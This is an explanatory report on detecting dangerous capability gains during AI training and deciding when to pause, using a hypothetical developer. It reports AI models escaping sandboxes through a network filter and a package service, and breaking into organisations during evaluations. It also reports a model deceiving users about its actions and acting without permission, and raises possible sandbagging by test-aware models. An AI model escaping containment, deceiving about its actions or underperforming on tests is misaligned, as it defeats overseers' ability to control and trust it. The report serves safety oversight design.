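Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, built a mathematical model of how a set of tests can miss a crossing. They rank the tests on a single scale of danger, from 0 to 10. Only a model whose true level is at least as high as a test's level can pass that test, and even such a model may fail. The test sensitivity, r(y), describes how thoroughly and reliably the tests cover level y. A developer detects that a model has crossed a threshold y* if the model passes any test between y* and its true level Y. The chance of this is

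P = 1 − exp(−∫ r(u) du), with the integral running from y* to Y.

This is a continuous version of the calculation for n independent tests that lie between the threshold and the true level. If each test has a chance d of revealing the ability, they all miss it with probability (1 − d)ⁿ. When r is constant, the integral is r times the distance past the threshold. Two units past the threshold, the tests detect the crossing 63% of the time if r is 0.5 and 98% if r is 2. Tests below the threshold don't enter the integral, so adding more of them doesn't help detect the crossing.

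Bova and colleagues compare two sets of tests, one four times as sensitive as the other. Sensitivities of 2 and 0.5 per unit of danger reproduce their published results. In the table, danger rises by one unit per time step, and the threshold is 5 in the first two rows. A miss means the tests have still not detected the crossing when the model reaches level 10.

| Coverage | More sensitive tests | Less sensitive tests |
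|---|---|---|
| Even from 0 to 10 | Average lag of 0.5 steps, almost no misses | Average lag of 1.5 steps, just under 10% missed |
| Sensitivity falls to 0.1 above level 6 | Average lag just under 0.5 steps, about 10% missed | Average lag of 1.27 steps, 40% missed |
| The same fall, with the threshold well above 6 | More than 80% missed | More than 80% missed |

Both sets do equally badly in the last row, because the stronger set is better only below the threshold. The average lag can also be misleading, because it includes only the crossings that the tests caught. When the weaker tests lost their coverage above level 6, their average lag fell from 1.5 steps to 1.27, although they missed about five times as many crossings. The crossings they did catch were mostly early ones.

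When Bova and colleagues concentrated the sensitivity on difficult tests, above level 6, the tests detected the crossing about one step later and tracked the model's progress towards it poorly. They recommend dividing a fixed budget between tests near the model's current level and tests of more severe dangers.

These numbers are invented for illustration. The model also has no false positives, so an extra test can never do harm. Bova and colleagues concluded that they could not easily derive r(y) from published evaluations by Apollo Research and METR. Their results are therefore a reason to check for gaps in coverage, but they don't show how many dangerous models developers miss.

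Harbour needs to detect that the model has crossed the alert level before it reaches the danger threshold, so it should have several tests between 12 and 40 hours. It also needs some above 40, in case the model jumps past the whole range between one evaluation and the next. METR's earlier set of tasks was unreliable above 16 hours, so it would have left most of the 12-to-40-hour range uncovered. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) likewise recommends testing at the critical level and within a margin of it. It adds that experts should agree on the threshold while designing the test, because arguing about it after seeing the result does more damage.

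If each test between 12 and 40 hours has a 50% chance of revealing the ability, five independent tests would miss it only 3% of the time. But tests often share weaknesses. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the prompts shared by one kind of test cannot reveal the ability. Six tests of that kind would then miss it 21% of the time. Three tests of that kind and three of another, with a separate 20% chance of failure, would miss it only 9% of the time, so Harbour gains more from adding a second kind of test than from repeating the first.

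### Why repeated tests cause false alarms

Medical researchers have long faced the problem of repeated testing, because they often check a trial's results before it ends. At a 5% significance level, a useless treatment has a 5% chance of appearing to make a difference at a single check. With five checks, the chance that this happens at least once is about 14%, according to a table in SISCER's *Interim Monitoring* (2023), a lecture on monitoring clinical trials.

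| Number of checks | Chance of a false alarm when data accumulate | Chance when the checks are independent |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8% | 10% |
| 5 | 14% | 23% |
| 10 | 19% | 40% |
| 20 | 25% | 64% |

In a trial, each check includes the patients from all the earlier checks, so the results tend to agree. *Sequential Analysis*, a textbook chapter, gives false alarm rates of 37% after 100 such checks and 53% after 1,000. Harbour tests a new checkpoint each time, so its results are closer to independent. If its seven full tests were independent and each had a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one would be 30%. The true figure is probably somewhat lower, because Harbour reuses its 100 tasks and some of the error repeats.

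*Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials* (Ciolino, Kaizer and Bonner, 2023) illustrates the danger with a simulated trial of a treatment with no effect. When each group had 143 patients, 45 had done well in one group and 29 in the other, a significant difference by the usual test. By the end of the trial, the difference was still 16 patients, but it was now well within the range of chance.

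### Boundaries and error budgets

Trial designers control this risk by limiting the total chance of error and dividing it among the checks. The table shows three traditional ways to divide a total of 2.5% among five equally spaced checks, using figures from SISCER. Each entry is the largest chance of error at which the researchers may declare a benefit.

| Check | Pocock | O'Brien–Fleming | Haybittle–Peto |
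|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.79% | 0.00025% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 0.79% | 0.06% | 0.1% |
| 3 | 0.79% | 0.42% | 0.1% |
| 4 | 0.79% | 1.13% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 0.79% | 2.07% | 2.1% |

Pocock's rule uses the same threshold at every check, but this leaves little of the budget for the last one, when the evidence is strongest. The O'Brien–Fleming rule requires overwhelming evidence early and is almost as lenient as an ordinary test at the end. The Haybittle–Peto entries add up to the budget, so the total risk of a false alarm stays within it however closely the results of the checks are related.

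The first two rules require researchers to fix the number of checks in advance. Lan and DeMets (1983) removed this restriction with alpha spending, where alpha is the total allowed chance of a false alarm. Researchers decide how much of alpha they may use by the time they have a given share of the planned data. In SISCER's example, a trial will end after 200 deaths. The cumulative chance of a false alarm may reach only 0.003% at the first check, after 58 deaths (29% of the planned data), then 0.25% after 110 deaths and 2.5% at the end. The limit at each check depends on the current and earlier checks but not on later ones, so the researchers can add a check without invalidating the first two.

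Harbour needs this flexibility because its quick check can bring a full test forward. But alpha spending assumes that earlier results do not affect when the next check happens, and Harbour's do. A simpler method suits Harbour better. It gives each full test a fixed share of the false-alarm budget before the test begins, and no further test gets a share once the budget is fully allocated. If every test uses fresh attempts, the total chance of a false alarm stays within the budget even if an earlier result brought a test forward.

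### Which mistake to limit

A tight limit on false alarms increases misses. A trial designer may accept this because the main fear is approving a useless drug, but Harbour has more to lose from missing a dangerous model. Trials can also require much weaker evidence of harm than of benefit. *A multi-centre, randomized, double-blind, placebo-controlled clinical trial of the efficacy and safety*, the protocol for a trial of chloroquine and other drugs, does this. At the first check, a signal of harm must be strong enough to occur by chance in only about one in 110 trials, and a signal of benefit in only about one in 130,000.

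Suppose Harbour's alert level is 35 of its 100 tasks, and the score has a standard error of five tasks. Harbour could choose one of three rules: raise the alarm only when the score is clearly above 35, when it is at least 35, or whenever it is not clearly below 35. The table applies each rule to a harmless model that can really solve 25 tasks and to a worrying one that can really solve 45.

| Alarm at a score of | False alarm in one test of the harmless model | At least one in seven tests | Worrying model missed in one test |
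|---|---|---|---|
| 43 or more | Less than 0.1% | 0.1% | 34% |
| 35 or more | 2% | 15% | 2% |
| 27 or more | 34% | 95% | Less than 0.1% |

The top rule follows the usual scientific practice of assuming that nothing is wrong until the data prove otherwise. Under this rule, a model at exactly 35 has only about a 5% chance of raising the alarm. Correcting for seven tests would raise the limit from 43 to about 47, and the test would then miss the worrying model two thirds of the time instead of one third. The bottom rule places the burden of proof on showing that the model is safe, but it would raise too many false alarms to be useful in practice. An alert level that includes a margin for test error already shifts some of the burden in that direction, so Harbour should not apply both corrections in full.

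A larger test makes both mistakes less likely. With 400 different tasks instead of 100, the standard error falls to 2.5 percentage points. If Harbour raised the alarm at 31%, it would have only a 6% chance of a false alarm across seven tests of the harmless model, and it would almost never miss the worrying one.

Rerunning the same tasks is no substitute for adding new ones. Suppose Harbour runs each of its 100 tasks ten times and treats the 1,000 results as independent. It would calculate a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points. But if the model gets the same result every time it repeats a task, the true standard error is still about 5 points, more than three times as large. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing evaluations, cites *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) for differences of this size. It also warns that the same model's score can differ between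 two evaluations by more than the reported gap between two different models.

### Stopping a test early

A full test takes Harbour five days, but if the model does very well on the first tasks, waiting for the rest wastes time. With an ordinary statistical test, stopping as soon as the result looks significant raises the error rate, just as repeated checks do. An anytime-valid test keeps its error rate no matter when the tester stops.

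*An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (2024) uses such a method to compare a model with an earlier version. The tester starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and, for each prompt, bets that the two versions will behave differently. If they behave the same, the bets give no advantage, and the chance of the stake ever reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20. Raising the alarm at 20 therefore keeps the false alarm rate to at most 5%. If the stake grows by 10% per prompt, it reaches 20 after 32 prompts. The tester can also allow for small, harmless changes by dividing the stake by a fixed amount after each prompt. At a tolerance of 0.05, the stake is divided by about 1.05 each time, and with the same 10% growth before the division, it would take 67 prompts to reach 20.

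*Anytime Validity is Free* (2025) notes, however, that the most popular test of this kind is usually much less likely to detect a real effect by the end of the data than the best fixed-length test. It may still be worthwhile for Harbour if stopping early saves several days of response time.

Work on such methods for language models has grown quickly. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) uses past models' results to choose which benchmark questions to ask, and lets the tester stop once the estimate is accurate enough. *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (2026) addresses whether an update has improved a model's accuracy, reduced it or left it about the same. It uses an AI judge to reduce the need for human labels, but cites a result that limits this saving, which matters for dangerous skills. If the judge is no more accurate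 than the model under test, using it and correcting its errors with human labels can cut the number of human labels needed by at most half.

These papers deal with ordinary benchmarks and behaviour such as toxicity. The methods should also work for hacking tasks, but they control only the error that comes from using a limited sample. If the tasks are too easy or the prompts are poor, an anytime-valid test gives the wrong answer even though its statistical error rate is valid.

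### Adding up small signs of faster growth

All the rules so far judge each checkpoint by its own score. A model that is improving slightly faster than expected may never give a single alarming score, although several mildly high ones in a row would be unlikely by chance. CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, is a method from factory quality control that adds up such signs:

S = max(0, S + x − k), with an alarm when S exceeds h.

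Here x is the latest reading's distance above its expected value, in standard deviations. The allowance k stops small random excesses from accumulating, and S never falls below zero, so a long run of low readings can't offset a later rise. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, recommends setting k to half the shift the user wants to detect, which gives the fastest detection for a given rate of false alarms. For a shift of one standard deviation, k is 0.5.

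*Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a textbook chapter, compares CUSUM, at k = 0.5 and h = 5, with a Shewhart chart. A Shewhart chart tests each reading separately and triggers an alarm when one reaches three standard deviations from the expected value. The table gives the average number of readings before an alarm.

| Shift in standard deviations | Single readings | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|
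| None (false alarm) | 370 | 465 |
| 0.5 | 155 | 38 |
| 1 | 44 | 10 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 |

CUSUM finds a small shift about four times as fast as single readings do, with fewer false alarms. Single readings are slightly faster for a large, sudden shift, so factories often use both. CUSUM still takes ten readings to find a small shift, and Harbour's whole run has only seven full tests, so CUSUM is more suitable for Harbour's daily quick check.

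Suppose Harbour expects its model to solve one more task on the quick check each day, and the readings have a standard deviation of two tasks. Here are invented results for six checkpoints.

| Day | Expected score | Actual score | x | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 22 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 21 | 24 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 22 | 24 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 23 | 27 | 2.0 | 3.5 |
| 5 | 24 | 27 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
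| 6 | 25 | 29 | 2.0 | 6.0 |

A single score raises the alarm only if it is more than six tasks above its forecast, and none of these is more than four above. CUSUM raises the alarm on day 6. Harbour must make the forecast before it sees these scores. If it fitted a new trend every evening, the forecast would follow the faster growth and the excess would disappear.

### What changes when the readings come from checkpoints

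The textbook figures assume independent readings and a correct forecast. Successive checkpoints share most of their training, and Harbour would probably test them on the same tasks. If those tasks suit the model enough to make every reading one standard deviation too high, S grows by 0.5 a day and raises a false alarm on day 11. Harbour can avoid this error by basing the forecast on the same tasks, because a constant advantage then raises the forecast as much as the readings.

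Overlapping data cause a similar problem. If Harbour smooths its readings by averaging the last five days, one lucky day affects five readings. *Online Change-Point Detection with Persistent Laplacian Features* (2026) gives a safe correction, which is to multiply the assumed variance of the summed readings by the number of overlapping periods, here five. The alarm limit then has to rise, so CUSUM loses much of its speed.

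*Continuous Monitoring via Repeated Significance* (2024) avoids assumptions about correlation between checks by requiring several significant results before a decision. If each of 20 checks has a 1% chance of a false alarm, the expected number of false alarms is 0.2, so the chance of four or more is at most 5%, however the checks are related. Waiting for four alarms would be dangerous if the model were improving faster. The method fits better when Harbour wants to relax its limits, because waiting then does little harm.

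A test can also saturate. Once the model solves nearly every task in the quick check, its score can no longer exceed the forecast, and S falls back to zero while the ability keeps growing. Harbour should replace the tasks well before then and run both sets together for a while to learn how their scores correspond. Harbour should also investigate a score far below the forecast, because a model that recognises tests could be underperforming.

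Recent attempts to monitor training runs suggest that CUSUM will work less well on them than in a factory. Wang (2026), in *When Rank Rises as LLMs Degrade*, used it during post-training of a language model with 0.6 billion weights. Wang damaged the model in three ways: by repeating eight examples, by making the updates too large, and by switching to mathematics problems at a high learning rate. CUSUM tracked statistics of the model's internal signals and detected all the damage within 10 to 60 steps. But it warned earlier than the ordinary loss on unseen text in only one of nine comparisons, and by just ten steps. It also raised false alarms on healthy runs that Wang had not used to set the limits. One popular statistic rose when repetition damaged the model, so a monitor that checked only for a fall would have rated the worst checkpoint as the healthiest.

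Kakati (2026), in *Improving Signals, Declining Encoder*, tested CUSUM and two similar methods on small image networks that were losing something they had learned. The best combination of method and signal, chosen with hindsight, caught 9 of 26 declines in time and also raised some alarms in networks that were not declining. Kakati set the alarm thresholds using runs with a different mix of images, which may have made the methods look worse than they are.

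A third study, *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026), tested whether two GPT-5.6 models could predict which training runs would fail. The models received a tenth of each run's record, ending shortly before the failing runs went wrong. They rated a failing run as more likely to fail than a healthy one about 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With only the run's first tenth or its settings, they did little better than guessing.

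All three studies looked for damage or failure rather than growing ability, and two of them used very small networks. Harbour's quick check measures the skill it cares about more directly than these signals did, so it may do better. Given these results, Harbour still has good reason to test its alarm on healthy earlier runs that it did not use to set the limits, and to compare it with a simple signal such as the loss.

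### A quick screen followed by a full test

With CUSUM and a limit on single readings, Harbour's daily quick check can act as a screen for the full test. Whether this catches more crossings depends on whether Harbour still runs the full test when the screen finds nothing.

Suppose each daily screen catches half of the crossings that ordinary prompts can reveal, and five screens can run before a crossing becomes dangerous. The full test, which includes fine-tuning, catches 95% of all crossings. In the last column, we assume the screen cannot detect one crossing in five.

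| Design | Missed if the screen can see every crossing | Missed if one in five is invisible to it |
|---|---|---|
| One screen, with a full test only if it raises a flag | 53% | 62% |
| Five daily screens, with a full test only after a flag | 8% | 26% |
| One scheduled full test, with no screen | 5% | 5% |
| Five daily screens and the scheduled full test in any case | 0.4% | 1.3% |

For the first row, the calculation is 1 − 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.525. With five screens, the chance of at least one flag rises to 1 − 0.5⁵, or 97%, but only if the screens' errors are independent. More screening can't reduce the 20% of crossings that no screen can detect. Using the screen to decide whether to run a full test therefore makes detection worse than using no screen, in both columns.

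The last row is also optimistic because it assumes that when a full test after a flag misses the ability, the scheduled test has an independent 95% chance of finding it. If both tests would make the same mistake, the miss rate returns to 5%. The screen's more reliable benefit is speed. With 30 days between full tests, a crossing happens 15 days before the next one on average, whereas the daily screen flags a visible crossing after an average of two checks.

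The screen's alarm limit should be low because a false flag leads only to an extra test. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) describes a low-compute monitor that flags checkpoints where a model has begun to behave badly. The team chose its alarm limit using a score that treats precision (the share of flags that are correct) as twice as important as recall (the share of dangerous checkpoints that the monitor catches). A monitor with 95% precision and 60% recall scores 0.85, while one with 60% precision and 95% recall scores 0.65. That preference may make sense if a flag stops the training. For a screen that only calls for a better test, Harbour should treat recall as twice as important as precision, so that the second monitor scores 0.85 and the first 0.65.

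If the screen raises a false flag on 2% of days, Harbour can expect 2.4 extra full tests in a 120-day run, which add 12 days of work. If each full test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the extra tests raise the chance of at least one false alarm from 30% to 38%. Harbour's team can fit in the extra work during pretraining but not after day 100, when it would have to either pause the run after a flag or continue training without an answer.

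## Decide what happens when a threshold is crossed

If the quick check raises a flag after day 100, when Harbour's testers have no time to spare, pausing the run for a false flag does less harm than training on after a real one. At a false-flag rate of 2% a day, Harbour can expect 0.4 false flags in the last 20 days of training. If each one holds up the run for the five days of a full test, the expected delay is two days, or slightly more if the team has to finish another test first. Harbour can make this choice, and the harder ones that follow an alarm, more calmly before the run than during it.

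### Six actions, from mildest to most drastic

Developers have taken most of the actions below in practice, but the deadlines are only examples for a company like Harbour.

| Action | When Harbour takes it | Who decides | How quickly | Evidence needed before work goes on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirm with a fuller test | The quick check raises a flag, or a full score comes close to the alert level | Head of testing | Within a day | The fuller test stays below the alert level |
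| Restrict tools and access | A full score reaches the alert level | Head of safety | The same day | The new limits withstand attacks by the current checkpoint |
| Tighten security | A full score reaches the alert level | Head of security | Within five days | Hired attackers fail to copy the weights |
| Hold the run at a checkpoint | Safeguards will be late, or an urgent alert has no innocent explanation | Staff on duty, or an automatic system | Within 30 minutes | Harbour has found the cause, fixed it and tested the fix |
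| Roll back to an earlier checkpoint | Recent training has made the model behave worse | Chief scientist and head of safety | Within a week | The earlier checkpoint passes the same tests, and the training has changed |
| Stop the run for good | The model has passed the danger threshold and no available safeguard is adequate | The board | Within two weeks, with the run on hold | None for this run; a new run needs a new safety argument |

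Harbour should fix the number of confirmation tests in advance. If a model is exactly at the alert level, each test has about a 50% chance of scoring below it, so a team that can repeat the test until it gets a low score has an 88% chance of getting one within three independent tests.

Restricting tools can remove the immediate danger without stopping all work. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company responded to the Hugging Face attack by pausing its leading models in research jobs that could run code or use tools with a route to the internet. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then reviewed each job to decide whether it could resume. It moved safety and alignment work to more secure systems first, which makes sense because other jobs may need the resulting safeguards before they can resume.

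Better security takes longer to put in place. In mid-August, many jobs involving OpenAI's Astra model were still on hold because engineers had not yet moved them to systems that met the new standard.

A hold loses little work, since Harbour saves a checkpoint every hour. But pausing training only stops the model from learning more. Copies already running in tests or helping Harbour's staff can still do damage, so the hold has to cover them too. A rollback suits a bad habit better than a dangerous ability, which would probably return when training resumed.

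Harbour can take these actions in order when a test score rises slowly. If an agent is breaking out of its test environment, Harbour should hold the run first and confirm afterwards.

### What set off the pauses of 2026

By early December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly stopped or delayed major work at least five times. Neither company named a scheduled capability test as the sole reason for any of these decisions.

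| Case | What the company did | For how long | What set it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July and August | Paused RL on its latest models for release, and held its largest planned RL run | Two weeks for the pause; until 28 August for the large run | An incident, together with early evidence of dangerous hacking ability |
| OpenAI, from 20 September | Halted training and evaluation of its most capable models | 11 days | Continuous monitoring, which caught an incident |
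| OpenAI, late September | Shelved GPT-6.1 Astra | For good | Internal tests of behaviour before release |
| Anthropic, summer | Paused higher-risk RL environments and external hacking evaluations | Several weeks | Apparently its own incidents |
| Anthropic, reported around 1 December | Delayed pretraining of new advanced models | Six weeks | A decision that Anthropic calls independent of any incident |

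OpenAI said it took its August measures because of the Hugging Face attack and preliminary evidence that Astra might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability, at which its policy requires safeguards even during development. OpenAI did not say where this evidence came from, so a scheduled test may have played a part. But it imposed the first restrictions straight after the attack, and decided only on 7 August that Astra might be at the Critical level. It then extended its monitoring to all use of Astra with tools. While the large run was on hold, OpenAI used smaller runs to study the model's behaviour and check its safeguards. It restarted the large run on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

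On 20 September, a research model in training exploited a misconfigured network filter, gained limited access to the internet and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI then halted the training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days. The Insider reports in *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* that training resumed on 1 October without internet access. Kahn (2026) points out in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that the company's security upgrades after the Hugging Face attack were insufficient.

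Tests did stop GPT-6.1 Astra, but they measured how the model behaved rather than what it could do. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal (quoted by Mowshowitz) that the model was more deceptive than GPT-6 Astra about which actions it had taken. Jain said it also went ahead with tasks without asking the user's permission, and sometimes used outside tools even when that might be unsafe. OpenAI hopes to roll back to the same base model and run RL again, which would keep the expensive pretraining and discard the later stage.

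At the end of August, Anthropic described its pause of higher-risk RL environments in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). A month earlier, it had disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, Anadolu Agency reported. The timing suggests that these incidents led to the pause.

Five cases from two companies are a small and biased sample. The public may never hear about a scheduled test that led a developer to strengthen its safeguards, whereas a break-in is hard to hide. The cases therefore don't show that capability tests are useless. Evidence of capability determined how strict the safeguards for Astra had to be. But OpenAI could not have learned from a hacking test score that a network filter had a gap. Harbour's plan should allow any of the six actions in response to an incident or a monitoring alert, without waiting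 for the next test.

### The time between an alert and a stop

Business Today reports that in September OpenAI's monitoring system flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began to review the alert three minutes later. Diario TI's *OpenAI ya puede cortar en 35 segundos cualquier experimento con sus modelos* reports that the run should have stopped automatically but didn't, that there was confusion about whether to stop it, and that someone ended it by hand two and a half hours later. Instant detection would have shortened the episode by at most 15 minutes.

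OpenAI had published a rule for such cases a month earlier. When the monitoring system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't show conclusively within 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. If the rule applied to the September breach, the run continued five times as long as it should have.

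The rule is still a good one because it makes a pause the default when staff are unsure. In June, the staff on call had instead advised that a hacking test could go on after an alarm. A pause is also cheap. If a run costs $1 million a day, a three-hour pause costs $125,000. If pausing on a real alert would prevent a break-in that does $100 million of damage, the pause is worth making whenever the chance that the alert is real exceeds 1 in 800.

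On 9 November, OpenAI announced Control Room, a central system for stopping research jobs. Control Room must approve each request a job makes for more model output, and output ends within 35 seconds of a stop order. The system is separate from researchers' experiment code, so a fault in that code should not prevent a stop. If Control Room fails, all requests to the models stop until it works again. The Insider reports that this precaution already applied to research on the most advanced models and that OpenAI planned to extend it to the rest within days.

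Control Room addresses the mechanical failure in September better than the human one. The monitoring system can trigger a stop directly, but when people have to decide, a 35-second switch doesn't help while they argue about whether to use it. Harbour should therefore let anyone on duty hold a run without asking a manager, and promise not to penalise honest false alarms.

Monitoring on this scale is expensive. In August, OpenAI put the overhead at roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored (the compute models use to produce output), though the figure varies widely between jobs. If Harbour spends ten million dollars on inference during RL and testing, monitoring all of it adds about two million. A run that costs a million dollars a day loses that much in two idle days, so the monitoring pays for itself if it prevents one halt as long as OpenAI's in September.

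### Safety cases for a training run

Stopping a run quickly limits the damage after something has gone wrong. OpenAI also wants its teams to argue in writing that a run is safe enough before it begins or continues. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, proposes structured safety documentation before any leading RL run can continue. The company describes full safety cases as an aspiration and admits that making them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power will be difficult. The guidelines cover only RL training, not the use of models inside or outside the company, as The Indian Express notes in *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

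*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* (Bu 卜) describes the process in the most detail. The training team explains how it will keep the model's behaviour in line with its developers' intentions, and how it will contain and monitor the model. Someone from another team then writes a dissent, looking for holes in the argument and estimating the risk independently, and the training team has to respond. The case then goes to senior leaders, including a head of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, any one of whom can veto the run.

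Approval can also lapse during training. If nobody acknowledges a priority alert within a set time, the run pauses automatically. If someone discovers a problem that could invalidate the safety case, such as a new security flaw, OpenAI must immediately start a plan to pause every affected run. The guidelines also call for limits on how often a model recognises that it is being tested, and work may not proceed if a model exceeds them. OpenAI does not seem to have published these limits.

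The vetoes go further than the decision process in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's main safety policy. Under that policy, an advisory group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects them, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions. If three leaders judge independently and each has a 60% chance of blocking a dangerous run, the chance that at least one blocks it is 94%. But vetoes also cause more unnecessary delay. If each leader has a 10% chance of blocking a safe run, at least one will do so 27% of the time.

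In practice, the three leaders would read the same safety case and face the same commercial pressure, so the benefit is smaller. Mowshowitz would also give a veto to the board and to members of the technical staff, so that the vetoes are not all held at one level of management. *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, an older commentary, uses the 1986 launch of the space shuttle Challenger to argue for several veto holders. Engineers had advised against launching in the cold, but their managers reversed the recommendation under pressure the night before. The engineers would have stopped the launch if they, and not only their managers, had held a veto.

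By November, OpenAI had adopted part of the proposal and required an approved safety case for every research job in which a model works as an agent. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes reviews at three stages: research, use by the company's own staff, and release. A model must pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on containment and monitoring, because it is less certain of the model's behaviour. Once the model has wider access, its own behaviour and the safeguards built into the product matter more. The advisory group "may" review these decisions, so the company has a lot of discretion.

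Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, doubts that such a process can control the speed of AI development. Westover criticises a version in which a company must convince outside auditors with its argument before it can release a model. One objection is that this slows development too late, when danger is already close and the company may find it has less ability to slow down than it expected. OpenAI's guidelines partly avoid this problem because they apply during training. Harbour can reduce it further with a safety buffer if its estimates of growth and response time are sound.

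Westover's other main objection is harder to answer. Nobody yet knows, even in theory, how to make a convincing case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Reviewers would have to rely on judgement while under strong pressure to approve, and could approve a dangerous model. OpenAI's version is more exposed to this risk than the one Westover criticises, because the people with a veto work for the company.

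Even so, a flawed safety case can be useful if it makes a team write down its assumptions. Feakins and colleagues want safety arguments to guide development from the start, and the September guidelines come closer to this than a single review before release would. Harbour should treat its safety case as a list of conditions that can stop a run, never as proof that the run is safe.

### Promises to halt

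A developer can also publicly promise to stop under certain conditions. Of the twelve company policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, eight set conditions for halting development and nine for halting deployment. Naver, Amazon and xAI promise only to halt deployment, which would not have helped with any of the break-ins that happened during training or testing. The comparison dates from December 2025, so it includes an Anthropic policy that has since changed.

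These promises differ in strength. Meta says it will stop development if a model reaches its critical risk threshold and Meta cannot reduce the danger. OpenAI requires safeguards during development at its Critical level, so it would pause only if the safeguards were not good enough. The Decoder reported that OpenAI can also adjust its requirements if, for example, another company releases a high-risk model.

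Measure 4.2 of the EU's Code of Practice is broader than most company promises. Developers who sign the Code may continue to develop, release or use a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. They must act before proceeding if the risks are unacceptable or if they can foresee that the risks soon will be. On day 45 of Harbour's first run, the model could solve 50 tasks and was gaining one a day. Harbour could foresee that it would reach the danger threshold of 60 in ten days, so the measure would probably already have required Harbour to act.

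The measure doesn't always require a pause, because better safeguards may make the risk acceptable. The developer also makes the judgement itself. The word "soon" is open to dispute, but Harbour could make it much clearer by defining it as the time until its next test plus its response time.

Anthropic's earlier policy promised to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. The version that took effect in February 2026 dropped this pledge, and Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Anthropic argues that if a careful developer pauses alone, less careful ones will set the pace and the careful one will lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. This argument is serious because a pause by one company does not stop its rivals from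 reaching the same danger threshold a few months later.

The case against the change is that a company is most tempted to cut corners in a close race, so the new condition removes the promise when it would matter most. The condition also requires Anthropic to judge its own lead, which outsiders can't easily check. If every developer adopted the same condition and no one had a clear lead, no one would have to pause, even if all of them considered their models dangerous.

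OpenAI and Anthropic both paused voluntarily within months of the change, which Transformer, an AI news publication, had covered under the headline *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026). Companies can therefore pause without a formal pledge, at least briefly after an embarrassing incident. No company has yet paused for a long time while a close competitor carried on, which is the situation the pledge was meant for.

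### Conditions for resuming

A pause also needs a condition for ending it. In August, OpenAI said that it would pause its largest run until it had validated its safeguards and gathered more evidence of good behaviour, but it did not say how much evidence would be enough. Outsiders therefore could not tell whether the restart on 28 August met the original standard or a lower one.

Conditions are harder to relax if they are fixed in advance. During a pause, the company can see what it is losing every day, but it can't see an attack that the pause may have prevented. OpenAI says that its pause hurt it competitively and that it decided without knowing whether other companies applied comparable standards. A manager in that position can easily find a reason why the latest evidence is good enough. If Harbour wrote its conditions before the run, the manager would have to argue that Harbour had met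 them or openly propose changing them.

After an incident, Harbour could require four things before it resumes:

- Its staff can explain how the incident happened and reproduce it on an isolated copy.
- Its strongest model fails to escape in 300 attempts against the repaired system.
- A replay of the incident raises an alarm within 15 minutes, and a practice stop works.
- Someone outside the training team has reviewed this evidence, and no veto holder objects.

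Even if all 300 escape attempts fail, the true success rate could be as high as 1% per attempt, at the 95% confidence level. In a run with 100,000 attempts at training tasks, that rate would mean up to 1,000 escapes. The real number would probably be much lower, because a model instructed to escape should succeed more often than one doing ordinary work. Still, Harbour can't rely on the escape test alone, so it also needs to test the alarm and the stop.

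The main objection to fixed conditions is that they go out of date. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped through a service that supplied software packages. In September, a model got out through a network filter. A condition that covered only the package service would have let training resume after the first escape without preventing the second. Harbour should therefore require a result, such as no route to the internet, rather than the repair of one gap. Such a condition is harder to test, but it still applies when the model finds a new way out.

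Thresholds also become outdated as tools and defences change. Harbour can update them by applying stricter conditions at once and looser ones only from the next run. Even if a manager then convinces Harbour that a threshold is outdated, that would not release the model already on hold. Harbour should also set a date for reviewing each pause, and keep the run on hold if the review is late or inconclusive.
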